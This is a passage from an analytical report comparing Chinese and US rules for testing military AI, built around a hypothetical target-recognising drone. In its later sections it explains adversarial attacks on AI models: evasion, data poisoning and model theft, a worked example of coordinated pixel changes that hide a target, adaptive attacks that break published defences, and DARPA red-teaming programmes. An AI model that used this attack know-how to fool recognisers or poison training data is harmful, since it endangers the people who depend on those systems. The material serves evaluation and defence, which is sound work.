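One of the most detailed public schemes is *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society whose standards are voluntary. Universities, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and technology companies drafted it, and no PLA unit is among the listed drafters. The content is still military, since a swarm is scored on judging how dangerous an enemy is and whether that enemy is attacking, defending, retreating or feinting.

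The scheme has four parts, each with three capabilities, and 39 indicators in all:

| Part | Capabilities | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Perceiving, understanding, predicting | 8 | Share of real targets detected |
| Decision-making | Breaking down tasks, allocating them, replanning | 10 | Share of sudden events after which the mission still succeeds |
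| Autonomous planning | Routes, coordination, monitoring and replanning | 10 | Share of potential conflicts between paths avoided |
| Motion control | Normal control, control under disturbance, safety control | 11 | Gap between planned and actual path |

Many of the indicators are simple fractions, and the choice of fraction matters. In the earlier example of 100 launchers and 900 lorries, the low threshold (95 launchers and 18 lorries marked) gives a detection rate of 0.95 and an identification accuracy, the share of all objects classified correctly, of 0.977. The high threshold (80 and 2) gives 0.80 and 0.978. Accuracy barely changes because the recogniser correctly leaves nearly all the lorries unmarked at both thresholds. On these two indicators, the low threshold therefore looks better, even though it shows the crew nine times as many lorries wrongly marked as possible targets.

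Another indicator, warning accuracy, does penalise false alarms, because it is the share of the system's threat warnings that prove real. CICC gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum for a system entering complex combat. Even if testers counted every mark as a warning, the system would pass at the low threshold, with 95 of 113 marks correct, or 0.84.

The weights come from a mixture of expert judgement and data. Experts first rank the indicators by importance. The next step measures how much the systems under evaluation differ on each one. If there are K systems and system k scores vₖ on an indicator, its share of the total is hₖ = vₖ / Σv, and the entropy of the shares is:

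e = −(1 / ln K) Σ hₖ ln hₖ

An indicator's entropy, e, is 1 when every system scores the same on it and falls as the scores spread out. Each indicator's raw weight is proportional to 1 − e, so an indicator counts for more if it separates the candidates. The evaluator then goes down the experts' ranking and divides each indicator's raw weight by that of the next. If the result is below 1, meaning the lower-ranked indicator has the larger raw weight, the evaluator replaces it with 1. The evaluator then calculates the final weights from these ratios so that they add up to 1.

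Suppose three swarms score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on threat assessment and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on recognising enemy intentions, and these rates enter the formula unchanged. Then 1 − e is 0.00475 for threat assessment and 0.0794 for intentions. If the experts rank intentions first, the ratio is 16.7, so intentions get 94% of the weight and threat assessment gets 6%. If they rank threat assessment first, the ratio is inverted to 0.06 and then raised to 1, so each gets half. With these scores, threat assessment can't get more than half the weight, however important the experts think it is. Ranking threat assessment first instead of intentions raises the weakest swarm's mark for this capability from 0.32 to 0.50.

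The evaluator repeats the procedure for the 12 capabilities and multiplies the weights to get a total between 0 and 1. A total below 0.35 is graded "simple intelligence", one from 0.35 to 0.75 "group collaboration", and one above 0.75 "group intelligence". The top grade describes a swarm that recognises moving targets, plans far ahead, avoids moving obstacles and quickly reorganises after losses.

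This method has several weaknesses as a way to approve a weapon. The weights depend on which swarms are compared, so adding a weak competitor can change another swarm's grade. With only one candidate, the formula fails because ln 1 is zero. A weighted average can also hide a failure on one indicator. If all 39 indicators had equal weight, a swarm that scored zero on threat assessment and 0.8 on everything else would total 0.78 and receive the top grade.

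*Bridging Quantitative Scoring and Qualitative Grading* (2025), from the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering and two universities, offers a partial remedy. For each grade, its method requires minimum scores on individual indicators as well as a minimum total. The researchers tried the method on data from a deep-space system.

The CICC scheme also has flaws that a trial run would probably have exposed. Evaluators must convert all the indicators to a common scale, but the scheme omits the method, which matters because a lower number is better for some indicators, such as path length and response time. Two replanning indicators appear twice. In one of those places, the definitions of the start and finish times are reversed, so anyone who followed them literally would record a negative response time.

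More important for assurance, the scheme sets no number of trials and no margin of error, so 8 correct warnings out of 10 count the same as 800 out of 1,000. It has no indicator for whether a person can understand the swarm's decisions or stop it, and no rule for what happens after retraining. Its "safety control" heading concerns the survival of the swarm and its mission. The heading covers errors in estimating position, detection of anomalies, energy use and two measures of how well the swarm's network recovers from an attack, but not harm to people. This omission is only modest evidence of Chinese priorities, because an effectiveness standard naturally concentrates on effectiveness and another document could deal with civilians.

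CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) is much closer to what a test engineer would want. Its drafters include Beihang University, institutes from the shipbuilding, ordnance, aviation and electronics industries, and the University of Warwick in Britain. It defines reliability as keeping performance within an acceptable range despite distribution shift, hostile interference or failed components. Test data must include extreme conditions and combinations of disturbances. The system must have a set response when a model's output is uncertain, such as an automatic recheck, human intervention or a cautious decision. Developers must keep at least one stable earlier version to return to. The standard lists 18 test techniques, including deceptive patches and sensor spoofing, and has sections on explainability and human error.

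However, the drafters leave many of the limits to the developer. For example, they recommend setting a minimum share of extreme and abnormal cases in the training data but give no figure, so a firm could choose 1%. CICC followed this in November 2025 with *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. Together, these documents are progress on paper compared with the scattered standards that Chinese authors described a few years earlier. They show that parts of the defence industry know what to test for, but because they are voluntary, they are not evidence that anyone has applied them to a PLA weapon.

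### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Procurement notices offer evidence slightly closer to practice. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help sort and translate the notices, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers.

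Many of the notices give the supplier three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work. Most budgets are fairly small, and the researchers found no requests for major weapon systems. They think many notices are for trial purchases or prototypes, and that the PLA may not expect much from any single project. Open requests also help the PLA reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, though many notices require suppliers to have been in business for at least three years.

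Some requests ask for a kind of robustness, that the system works against an opponent. The PLA wants facial recognition that resists spoofing or works on people in masks, and algorithms that counteract enemy jamming. One request for deepfake detectors includes three benchmark datasets, which would let a buyer compare detectors on the same material.

A few notices include numerical requirements, and some of these ask for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. If that means one wrong capture per 10 million attempts, a tester would need, by a rule of thumb, about 30 million independent attempts without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. Over six months, that is nearly two attempts a second, day and night. A supplier could run that many stored pictures through the software, but could hardly test the camera on that many different people in different light. The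 buyer probably has to trust the supplier's figure or accept an easier test.

Probasco and colleagues report no requests for explainability and no acceptance tests. This is weak evidence that the PLA does not ask for them. The researchers were studying what the PLA wants to buy, did not count requests by technique or task, and had no access to classified notices. Acceptance terms may also be in unpublished contracts. Other researchers will struggle to check because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

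### Is a fast prototype a test?

Giving a cheap prototype to a real unit is a form of testing, so a three-month deadline does not by itself mean poor testing. Soldiers may find problems in a week that engineers would not have thought to look for, and if a targeting aid turns out to be useless, the PLA has lost a small contract. Probasco and colleagues interpret the deadlines as a sign that the PLA wants to learn quickly what works and what fails in different operational environments.

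Treating a successful trial as approval would be dangerous. A unit that tries out a recogniser between April and July will probably never test it in snow. If the commander likes it, other units may want copies before anyone has searched for the conditions in which it fails. The risk therefore depends on whether a promising prototype must then go through full test and appraisal, which no public source settles. It is also unclear whether a decision aid running on an ordinary computer counts as "equipment" under the 2022 regulation. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced something the PLA adopted, and they have no data on how any of the systems performed in tests.

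Trial results also depend on who uses the prototypes. According to the same study, the PLA sees AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But those officers must also notice when the machine's advice is bad. A trial might reveal that ordinary officers accept nearly everything the system proposes, but using hand-picked staff would hide this problem. Probasco and colleagues warn that overreliance on such aids could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, though this is a forecast, not a finding from the notices. They do not treat the PLA's short deadlines as a failing, and cite them as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing.

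## What testing must an American AI system pass before it is fielded?

American rules specify what evidence testers must collect about a military AI system, and officials then decide whether the system is good enough to buy or field. No rule sets a score that every system must reach. The rules are public and some deal specifically with AI, which isn't true of any known PLA regulation. The amount of testing a system gets still depends on its cost, the kind of AI it uses and whether anyone waives the requirements.

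The small armed drone with its target recogniser shows how this works.

### Which rules apply to the drone?

| Source | Status | What it covers | Can the department waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10 of the US Code | Law | Operational testing of major programmes; live-fire testing of many major weapons | Only where the law allows |
| Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Binding department policy | Operational and live-fire testing, with special procedures for AI | Yes, except for what the law also requires |
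| Guidebooks of February and September 2025 | Advice | Methods for developmental testing | There is nothing to waive |

Title 10, which governs the armed forces, bars a major programme from moving from limited early production to full production until it completes initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat. The law does not stop officials from buying a weapon that did badly. A similar rule covers live-fire testing, which checks whether a system survives realistic attack and whether its weapons destroy what they hit. The defence secretary can waive full live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

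According to POGO, a watchdog group, a programme is major if it costs more than a set threshold, or if the director or the defence secretary designates it major. A cheap drone would probably not qualify unless the army bought a great many. Its testing requirements would therefore come almost entirely from department policy, which the department can change.

Instruction 5000.98 sets that policy for operational and live-fire testing in general, and Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes, so being cheap or urgently needed does not exempt the drone. The test director approves exceptions for programmes on the office's oversight list, but the manual names no approver for other programmes.

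The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the recogniser did. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would not cover the drone's flight software if that were trained this way. The department plans to update the manual when test methods for both mature. The gap already matters because US commanders are using generative AI in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that they used the language model Claude, inside a targeting platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

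### Developmental testing

Engineers would test the drone before any soldier used it. The February 2025 Department of Defense guidebook for government test teams starts from the fact that nobody can test such a system exhaustively. The guidebook therefore recommends testing throughout development, which for the drone would involve several kinds of work:

- Testers assess the data. They would check whether the pictures include launchers under netting and at dusk, whether the labels are right, and whether near-copies of the training pictures have slipped into the test set.
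- They test the model by itself. A confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect marks, shows how often the recogniser misses launchers and how often it marks something else.
- They test the model as part of the drone. A recogniser that does well on a laboratory computer may do worse with a vibrating camera and a small processor.
- They test the crew and the drone together. One aim is calibrated trust, which means that people rely on the system as much as its performance deserves.
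- They keep testing after the drone enters service, because its software and surroundings will change.

Testers can also prevent some problems by helping to write the requirements. They can replace "finds launchers reliably" with a requirement they can test, such as "finds 95% of launchers under netting, by day, from 600 metres". Test results can also change how commanders plan to use the drone. If the recogniser fails at dusk, the army can pay for more training data or restrict the drone to daylight.

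The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically and the automation of tasks on human-operated systems. It therefore probably does not cover a remotely flown drone with a recogniser, but it does apply if the drone can fly its own route after jamming cuts the radio link.

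When an operator no longer controls a system continuously, responsibility for safety moves, in the guidebook's words, "from the user to the designer, developer, and tester". A pilot can notice that a drone is drifting towards a village and turn it round, but if there is no pilot, someone must have foreseen the problem and tested the drone's response to it.

The guidebook offers several methods that suit this problem. Testers can build an assurance case, the structured argument that links claims to evidence. They can use runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the drone is about to break a limit. They can also certify the drone for one task at a time, for example approving it to search a road by day but not a town by night. Engineers can try the software on a cheaper surrogate aircraft first, and use automated searches to look for the boundaries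 at which its behaviour changes.

These methods help only if a programme chooses to adopt them, because the guidebook describes itself as "not a directive". It says the department's measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature. It also says developmental testers have often had little part in writing requirements, although under a separate department instruction they should start work at that stage.

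### What must operational testers plan, measure and report?

The binding manual governs operational testing. The Department of Defense requires the drone's test strategy to include data cards, which record where the data came from and how the developer processed them, and model cards, which describe what the recogniser can and cannot do. The strategy must also cover how the crew works with the machine, the safety of critical AI functions and monitoring in service. More detailed plans must state when and how often developers train the model, and which test data are real and which are synthetic.

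The manual separates the data into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a third set with the testers to measure the finished model. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It must contain none of the examples in the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions.

The independent set is probably the manual's most useful safeguard, because developers can tailor a system to test data they have seen, even unintentionally. If engineers keep adjusting the recogniser until it does well on the shared pictures, its score will rise faster than its ability to find launchers. Only pictures they have never seen can show the difference. Chinese researchers complained of having few shared test datasets, but a buyer also needs some test data that it withholds from suppliers.

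The test strategy must report accuracy and two other measures:

precision = launchers marked / all objects marked

recall = launchers marked / all launchers present

In the earlier example, moving from the low threshold to the high one cuts recall from 0.95 to 0.80 but raises precision from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy hardly changes, so a commander learns more from seeing all three measures than from accuracy alone.

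Precision also depends on how common launchers are. Let π be the share of vehicles that are launchers, r the recall and f the share of lorries that the recogniser wrongly marks. Then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

At the low threshold, which marks 18 of the 900 lorries, r is 0.95 and f is 0.02. On a test range where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, precision is 0.84. In a district where one in a hundred is a launcher, precision drops to 0.32, so about two marks in three are lorries, even though the recogniser tells the two apart just as well. A crew relying on a test from a range crowded with launchers would therefore have far too much confidence in each mark.

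The manual partly deals with this by requiring testers to define an adequate test. Its suggested criteria include how closely the test data match the intended place of use and how much they differ from the training data. But testers choose the criteria and the programme sets the required performance, so one programme could require a precision of 0.9 in realistic traffic while another accepted 0.5 on an empty range.

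Operational testers must examine the whole system, including the consequences of its errors. They also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. By contrast, the manual only lists what testing of the model alone "may include". Live-fire testing must include deliberate attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data.

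Testers must record unexpected behaviour, and reports must follow the department's general rules for operational and live-fire tests, with no separate format for AI. A report on the drone would therefore have to judge whether the drone is effective and suitable in use, whether it survives attack and whether its weapons are lethal enough, not just give the recogniser's scores.

The duties continue after fielding. The programme manager must write down in advance what will trigger retesting. Testers must help monitor the fielded system and detect drift in the incoming data promptly, for instance with automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version. If the developer retrains the recogniser for snow, the manager should already have a rule for whether to retest it. Like the public Chinese rules, the manual does not specify how large a change requires new tests, but it makes a named official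 responsible for deciding.

### What counts as trustworthy, risky or successful?

The three documents define success mainly in terms of the mission. In its manual, the Department of Defense judges AI systems by their "operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability, and lethality (as applicable)". Its February guidebook calls for continuous evaluation to ensure that the fielded system "aligns with operational goals". The goal in the September guidebook is "trusted mission capability across complex operational environments".

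The manual is less precise about trustworthiness, which its glossary does not define. The nearest entry is "reliable", which describes AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" that testers examine for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. Reliable AI must also give consistent and accurate outputs and recover quickly from interruptions. In the Department of Defense's September guidebook, testers establish trustworthiness by gathering evidence. Much of that evidence is about combat qualities such as survivability and lethality, so testers would judge a drone's trustworthiness largely by whether it can do its job.

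The manual first describes risk as "risks to the user", then lists risks to the test's objectives, the purchasing programme, the mission and the department's operations. The list does not mention civilians, but testers must consider them indirectly because they must also evaluate a system against the department's ethical principles and, for weapons, follow its directive on autonomy. The test of "consequences from potential system errors" could include the death of a lorry driver, but the manual does not specify whose harm testers must consider.

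The emphasis on the mission still gives civilians some protection, because poor precision wastes missiles as well as endangering lorry drivers. That protection is weaker when missiles are cheap and missing a launcher would have serious consequences. The manual does not limit how many false identifications a commander may accept.

### A smaller test office

The office responsible for the manual has lost much of its staff since publishing it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed a new acting director.

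Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times (2025) reported that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The GAO audit of June 2026 counted authorised civilian posts in each unit, which add up to 89. In an August letter to Hegseth, members of the congressional armed services committees cited the same audit but put the number of authorised civilian posts at 126 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

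| Measure | Before the order | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the office, civilian and military | 94 | 45, as ordered | Not known |
| Authorised civilian posts, by unit | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Authorised civilian posts, from the letter | 126 | 30 | Not known |
| Civilian posts in the land warfare unit | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | Not known |

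The first row counts people and the next two count posts, which may be vacant. The gap between 89 and 126 is harder to explain, though the count by unit may omit some posts. By any of these measures, the office lost at least half its strength at first. It has since regained some civilian posts, but few in the land warfare unit, which would probably oversee an artillery drone.

The shorter oversight list has not fully made up for the cut. Based on the count by unit, there were about three programmes per civilian post in the office before the order, nearly six just after it and almost four by January 2026. This measure is crude because some posts are administrative and some programmes need far more work than others.

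The order justifies the cut by saying that an internal review found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Cutting about 50 civilian staff cannot account for most of that sum, so the savings presumably come mainly from ending contracts. The members of Congress wrote that the department had not given them any analysis to justify the cut.

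Some former officials were less worried and thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The army, navy and air force still have their own organisations to run the tests. But each service also wants the weapons it tests, and a second opinion is most useful when the testers want a good result.

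GAO found that the changes streamlined certain processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and that some were overseeing weapons outside their expertise. When the support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO they feared troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have a reason to stress the danger because their office has shrunk, but the lost data and missing expertise are concrete problems.

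The cut could also delay the rules now most needed for military AI, which are those for testing generative AI and reinforcement learning. The manual will cover these methods only after someone develops good test procedures and writes the update. That will be harder for an office with fewer experts, although the department's AI and research offices could help.

Congress has resisted the cuts to the office. According to the letter, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. This requirement does not restore any particular number of posts.

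### The order to remove "blockers"

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. The list also includes data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and to refer other obstacles to higher officials for immediate decision.

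The board cannot waive Title 10, so a major programme must still complete its operational tests. If that law does not cover a smaller programme such as the drone, the board could presumably waive most of what the manual requires, including the independent dataset. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and is also responsible for delivering AI quickly. The department does not appear to have published the board's decisions, so it is unclear whether the board has waived any AI tests.

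The case for speed is based on the claim that military AI is a race. The strategy tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It says models months or years old are not good enough, and troops should try new systems and report problems "within days not years". Hegseth has said the department now treats barriers, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks", according to an article published by the US Air Force's Air University.

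This argument has some merit, because a recogniser that spends a year in formal testing may reach the front after the enemy has changed its camouflage. Soldiers can also die because a useful system arrived late, and those deaths will not appear in a test report. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

They object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It has gone from one to eight companies whose leading AI models can run on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also argue that hurried testing can slow adoption, because operators who do not know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it. The strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of seven priority projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry,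 the department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' progress.

Another criticism concerns replacing human testers with software. The manual tells testers to automate as much as possible, but War on the Rocks (2025), a defence publication, carried a warning that cutting human testers before automated tools are reliable could leave the military with neither. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the lack of proper evaluation as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

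Much of the disagreement is about whether use in the field can replace formal tests. Field use can reveal problems that soldiers notice, such as a confusing screen or a battery that fails in the cold, but it is much worse at revealing rare errors. If a unit runs 50 independent trials of the recogniser without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The crew may also never learn of some errors. If the system mistakes a lorry under netting for a launcher, the crew may strike it and report a destroyed launcher, and that report then becomes evidence that the system works.

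The strategy's measures of success do not fill this gap. The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and ties future funding mainly to the last two. A target recogniser that crews use constantly would score well on usage whatever its error rate. Figures on mission effect could reveal a high error rate, but only if someone checks what the strikes hit.

The department can speed up testing without cutting it. Involving testers early helps programmes deliver useful weapons on time, but an earlier GAO audit cited by the members of Congress found that the department's policies mostly failed to provide for this. As of August 2026, the department had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Both guidebooks also recommend testing early and repeatedly.

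A presidential memorandum signed in June 2026 also requires national security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test it for security and reliability, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, takes this to mean testing before deployment and monitoring in use. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum does not assign the work to an office or fund it, while it also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

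### Is the manual still in force?

The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed Manual 5000.101 in July 2026, with no change or cancellation shown. No later cancellation is publicly known, so the manual was probably still in force in late 2026.

The department has also continued to issue binding test rules since the AI strategy. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February, less than seven weeks after the order to remove blockers. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, approved it. Another recent department rule, for certain cyber capabilities, still requires testing under Instruction 5000.98. However, the official list of rules would not show a waiver for a single project, such as the drone.

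## How do the two sides prepare for an enemy who tries to fool their AI?

Most tests measure how a drone copes with conditions that the testers chose. In war the enemy chooses some of the conditions, and may study the drone's target recogniser to find out what makes it fail. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs or training data. There are three main kinds of attack:

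- Evasion means altering what a finished model receives so that it gives a wrong answer. IBM Research describes the alterations as slight. A pattern on a launcher's roof might stop the recogniser from marking it, although a person would still see a launcher.
- Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. The model can then do well on a test range and fail only in the conditions that the attacker picked.
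- Model theft means copying a model, or extracting information about it and its training data. This does the drone no immediate harm, but it lets the enemy practise evasion in private.

### Why random noise is the wrong test

A tester might check the recogniser by adding random speckle to its pictures. Some arithmetic shows why this misses the danger. Take a linear classifier, a much simpler recogniser that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

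score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, so n is 10,000. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The enemy can change each pixel by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. To lower the score, the enemy darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the score falls by:

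10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The worst case is therefore 100 times the typical random case, and the gap widens with the number of pixels, reaching 1,000 times at a million pixels.

Suppose a launcher scores 0.5 above the threshold for being marked. The deliberate change easily hides it. To do the same, random speckle would have to move the score by 50 times its typical amount, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. A tester could run 299 random trials, or even 299 billion, without seeing a failure. That would be good evidence that the system withstands random noise, but it wouldn't show whether an enemy could fool it.

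The enemy does not need to know the weights exactly either. Getting the direction right for 60% of the pixels and wrong for the other 40% still moves the score by 0.2, which is 20 times the typical random effect. A stolen model, or even a similar one, is therefore useful to the enemy. Real recognisers are not linear, so these exact figures do not apply to them, but real recognisers are also vulnerable to many small changes that all push the score the same way.

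### GARD and the defences that kept failing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to protect AI systems from attempts to fool them. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the well-known example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists its aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and a testbed for measuring those defences in realistic scenarios.

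The testbed was needed because researchers kept publishing defences that other researchers soon broke. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing them. The usual mistake was to test a new defence only against old attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls instead for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must design the attack again.

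The same paper recommends trying many attacks and scoring each picture by whichever attack did best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the recogniser on 40 pictures out of 100, with ten pictures in common. A tester who scores each attack separately would report that the recogniser is 60% accurate under attack. But an enemy who can choose the attack for each picture would fool it on 70 of them, so its accuracy against that enemy is 30%.

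Even researchers who tried to follow this advice often failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the defences' inventors had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. No single method worked against all 13, and the team concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. That may no longer hold, because AI agents can now write and revise attack code.

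The problem persisted in 2024. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a promising new defence gave very little robustness, and that running standard attack software was not enough to test it properly. It also noted that a bug in an attack can make a weak defence look strong. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models, where many academic tests still use attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

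GARD's researchers saw the same pattern. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that it failed against minor variations. Its answer was to publish the programme's tools, which came from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and two other organisations:

- Armory is a virtual testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, which researchers can alter.
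- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences that covers evasion, poisoning and model theft. It began outside GARD, which extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the physical world.
- The Self-Study repository contains defences that researchers already know to be broken, so that people can practise finding the faults.

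Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared this openness with cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. Armory uses known attacks, so it can't test a defence against an adaptive attack that nobody has designed yet. The broken defences may therefore be the most valuable part of the collection, because people can learn from them how to design new attacks. Because the tools are open, a Chinese test institute can use them as easily as an American one.

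GARD wound down in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it for that year and nothing for the next, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In the same article, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, is reported as telling an online CSIS event that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. Turek gave no figures for how well the defences work, and because most defences in this field fail, even state-of-the-art ones could be weak.

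HEART, one successor to GARD's tools, extends ART for military testers. IBM built it with the AI office's programme for test software, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. Testers can choose attacks by the type of change, by whether someone could carry them out physically and by how much the attacker knows about the model, according to IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART*. This makes basic tests easy to run and repeat, which fits the Pentagon manual's instruction to automate as much testing as possible. But a recogniser that withstands every attack in the library may still be vulnerable to others.

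### SABER's complaint about laboratory attacks

DARPA used GARD mostly to study whether models could withstand attack. Its next programme on the subject, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to study whether an enemy could really carry out such attacks on a battlefield. DARPA opened SABER to bids in March 2025.

DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that researchers have mostly shown attacks in settings where they control the data perfectly and can see inside the model. A real enemy must either obtain the model or attack without it. The enemy must also deliver the attack through a moving camera in changing light and weather, and the camera's software processes the picture before the recogniser receives it.

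With the linear classifier, an enemy who got 60% of the changes right moved the score by 0.2 instead of 1.0. Glare, distance and an awkward viewing angle could spoil a perfect pattern to a similar extent, because they change the pixels that reach the model. If a launcher normally scores 0.5 above the threshold, the pattern would hide it in the laboratory, where it lowers the score by 1.0, but not in the field, where it might lower the score by only 0.2.

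DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well these attacks work, and says nobody knows how close a real enemy would come to it. But the bound applies only to the attacks that researchers have studied, and few researchers have looked at attacks that combine several routes, such as breaking into a database to poison the next version of a model. The true risk to a fielded drone could be lower than the laboratory figures suggest, or it could come from a kind of attack that researchers haven't studied.

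In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the SABER programme, told potential bidders that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". A red team is a group that plays the enemy, with permission, to find weaknesses. According to his slides, the Pentagon had no adequate tools for such a team, no tested tactics, no suitable test ground and no guidelines for certifying its members.

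Three months earlier, the Pentagon's manual on testing AI had required live-fire testing to include deliberate attacks on the AI. If Bastian was right, the department had ordered tests it did not yet know how to carry out under realistic conditions. Bastian had a reason to exaggerate the gap, since SABER exists to fill it. But the other evidence also supports his claim, because GARD and HEART produced tools for testing models and data, not a team that could attack a vehicle on a range.

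### How the red team works

SABER pays contractors to devise attack techniques and another contractor to combine them into a single toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit to attack vehicles and drones that other developers have already built. DARPA chose systems that could enter service within one to three years.

The team may attack any point in the chain that feeds the AI, including the scene in front of the camera, the sensors, the stored data, the training process, the finished model and the links between them. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model. The rules still require attacks to focus on the AI. For example, the team may tamper with sensor data so that a vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

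The call for bids said that the team would receive no passwords, no hidden ways into the sensors and no copy of the model before an attack. DARPA's later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) said that the exercises would compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. This comparison should be one of the programme's most useful results, because guarding the model and the network may be the best protection if attacks work only with full knowledge, whereas the recogniser needs to improve if they work without it.

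SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data, for instance by deciding whether an object is a launcher. It excludes generative models such as chatbots. DARPA chose this focus because it expects military systems to use discriminative models widely soon. Bastian added that industry was already red-teaming generative AI while paying little attention to the older kind. This division of effort is sensible, but it leaves out the language models that US commanders have since used to generate and rank targets.

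SABER also aims only to assess vulnerabilities. Its FAQ says it "is not interested in defense", although the red team will give the developers feedback. Someone else must therefore pay to fix whatever the red team finds.

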